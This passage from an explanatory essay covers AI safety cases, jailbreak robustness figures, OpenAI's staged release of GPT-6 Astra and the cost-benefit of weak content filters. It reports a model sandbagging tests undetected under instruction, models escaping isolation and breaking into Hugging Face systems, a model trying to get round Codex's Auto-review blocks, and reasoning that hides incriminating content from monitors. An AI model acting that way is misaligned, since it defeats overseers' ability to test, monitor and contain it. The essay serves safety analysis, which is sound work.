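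The example also assumes that attempts are independent. A bypass posted online would help everyone at once and bring the example back to 24.5 added deaths. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues gave the developer three months to respond to a universal bypass and assumed that news of it wouldn't prompt anyone new to try. That seems optimistic if the bypass is widely reported.

The safety case must also show that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence offered is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. But Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows that a developer can switch off its own safeguards by accident, so this argument needs coverage tests as well as promises.

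Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that a model would behave in use as it had in tests, partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Astra did this under instruction, so it isn't evidence that the model fakes results on its own, but a new safety case could no longer assume that models are unable to fake their behaviour in tests.

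Much of the remaining evidence is "expert assessment". It is more useful to find out which inputs would reverse the decision than to choose the pessimistic value for every input, since Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf". In the example, a plausible change in the number of attempts would reverse the decision, which is a good reason to restrict access even though the central estimate passes.

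A developer can sometimes avoid the calculation. The AI Security Institute points out that the developer could instead argue that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards, or help society withstand the harm, for example by hardening critical infrastructure.

No large developer has shown that it can meet the full standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

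### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back and then released it with restrictions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model reaches that level if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

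OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and expanded its testing of the safeguards. It was already dealing with a July incident in which other OpenAI models, not Astra, escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the incident happened partly because those safeguards weren't running where the models were working.

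By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and now judged them sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Others were to get this access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

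The restriction had a clear basis in Astra's hacking ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main robustness figure comes from OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That cuts the failure rate from 41% to 8.5%, but if attempts were independent, someone who made eight would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

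OpenAI's system card for Astra explains two limits of its jailbreak tests. First, the tests run on the model without the classifiers that protect the public product, so they show what might happen after the classifiers miss something, but not how often they miss. Second, in the fixed tests, attacking models wrote the prompts to get past earlier models, which favours Astra. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half of these prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also ran adaptive tests, which Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series. Astra did better than earlier models in both the fixed and adaptive tests.

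The security company Gray Swan separately tested prompt injection with safeguards on. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

How well a filter on an agent's actions works also depends on whether the agent accepts a block. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a filter called Auto-review. After Auto-review blocked an action in a test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

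OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning, so a more capable model can make a filter less reliable even if nobody changes the filter.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. They could also interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. The announcement gives no false-block rate, so defenders could not tell from it how often to expect interruptions.

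Restricting the most dangerous functions was more defensible than giving everyone full access, and it let most people use the model sooner than a long delay would have. Outsiders can't check the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. The announcement gives the 91.5% but no minimum acceptable figure.

OpenAI did hold back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release.

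### OpenAI's release reviews

OpenAI set out its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes through research, use by staff, and public release, and a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

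OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. Staff then use the model outside isolation, where it can access the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. At this stage, the classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons are configured as they are in the public product. This prevents one kind of coverage gap, internal tools running with weaker filters than the public product.

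After release, investigators also look for misuse across several accounts. OpenAI investigates safeguard failures even if no harm followed, so a near miss can lead to a new review. Any employee can propose that the company publish the incident.

The most useful part of the procedure for other companies is the review of the model and safeguards together. But as with Astra, the procedure's value depends on how much evidence the reviewers demand.

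### Is a weak filter better than none?

There is a strong case for running a weak filter when the product is already in use. If missing one scam is considered as bad as 200 wrongful blocks, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of the chat service's permitted exchanges has to catch only about 5% of scams to be better than no filter. A filter that misses half the scams still stops 500 a day. Many of the people it stops are careless or impatient and won't look for a way round it.

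That calculation assumes nothing else changes, which may be wrong if the filter makes people feel safe. Suppose complaints and account checks already stop 60% of the service's 1,000 daily scams, so 400 succeed. The company adds a filter that misses half, then cuts the fraud team because the problem looks solved. If the smaller team stops only 20% of what the filter misses, 400 scams a day still succeed, and the filter also wrongly blocks some honest users. The company can make this less likely by publishing the miss rate internally and keeping the fraud team's budget separate from the filter's.

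A weak filter can also help most users while harming a few. Suppose it wrongly blocks 5% of permitted Swahili exchanges, or about 5,000 a day. If there are only ten Swahili scams a day, catching them all would justify at most 2,000 wrongful blocks, so Swahili speakers would be better off without the filter. But switching it off for them would soon attract scammers to Swahili, so the service needs a better check for that language.

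The most serious objection is that a company can use a weak filter to justify a launch that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the company wants to add a model that can give real help with a nerve agent. A filter that misses one of the 20 daily requests is much safer than no filter, but launching the model with it still adds one dangerous answer a day compared with not launching. As in the safety case, the company should subtract any harm people could do just as easily with other tools, but the rest results from the decision to launch.

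Whether a company should deploy a weak filter depends on whether it would offer the product without one. If it would, the filter needs only to do more good than harm, and the company should run it while building a better one. If the company would consider the product unacceptable without a filter, the launch depends on the filter, which has to meet the full requirement first.

### The chat service's decision

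The chat service already runs an old filter that misses about 5% of scams and wrongly blocks about 0.1% of permitted exchanges. The company has tested a replacement. To allow for gaps in coverage and availability, it lowered the share of scams that the filter itself may miss from 5% to 4%.

| Check | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | At most 9 of 390 scams in each of ten languages | 3 to 9; 1.5% overall | Pass |
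| False blocks | At most 10 of 17,000 permitted exchanges in each language | 2 to 9; 0.03% overall | Pass |
| Deliberate bypass | No method that answers more than five of eight requests, from 20 testers with 40 hours each | None found | Pass |
| Availability | At least 99.9% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Records | Engineers can reconstruct 100 random decisions | All 100 | Pass |
| Rollback | Engineers can restore the old version within five minutes | Four minutes | Pass |
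| Coverage | At least 99.5% of scams reach the filter | 94% | Fail |
| Scams missed by the whole product | At most 5% | 7.5% | Fail |

Engineers compared the model's 10 million daily answers with the filter's 9.8 million decisions and found that the filter had not checked 200,000 answers. These came from a partner's app that connects directly to the model. Reviewers estimate that the app carries only 2% of the traffic but 60 of the day's 1,000 scams. The filter misses about 15 of the other 940, so about 75 scams get through in a day, against a limit of 50.

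Because the company knows the coverage, it can compare its options. Each missed scam again counts as 200 wrongful blocks:

| Option | Scams let through a day | Permitted exchanges blocked or refused a day | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the old filter until the app is connected | 108 | 9,800 | 31,400 |
| Release the new filter with the gap | 75 | 2,900 | 17,900 |
| Release it and close the partner's app | 15 | 202,900 | 205,900 |
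| Release it and put the backup phrase list on the app | 39 | 3,900 | 11,700 |

Holding the filter back because it failed the coverage test would let more scams through, since the old filter has the same gap. Closing the app would meet the limit on scams but cut off 200,000 exchanges a day to stop 60 scams. The phrase list, which catches 60% of scams and wrongly blocks 0.5% of permitted exchanges, brings the number of scams getting through below 50 while blocking far fewer exchanges. Honest users will face five times the normal limit on false blocks, so the company should tell them why and give them a quick way to appeal.

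The head of safety therefore releases the new filter on every route it covers, orders the phrase list for the app and signs a 30-day waiver of the coverage requirement. Scammers may notice that the app is easier to use for scams. If scams on the app rise above about 87 a day, the product as a whole will let through more than 50, and the waiver will end early. If engineers haven't connected the app to the main filter by day 30, the waiver will lapse and the company will have to decide again, using a month of figures from the app.
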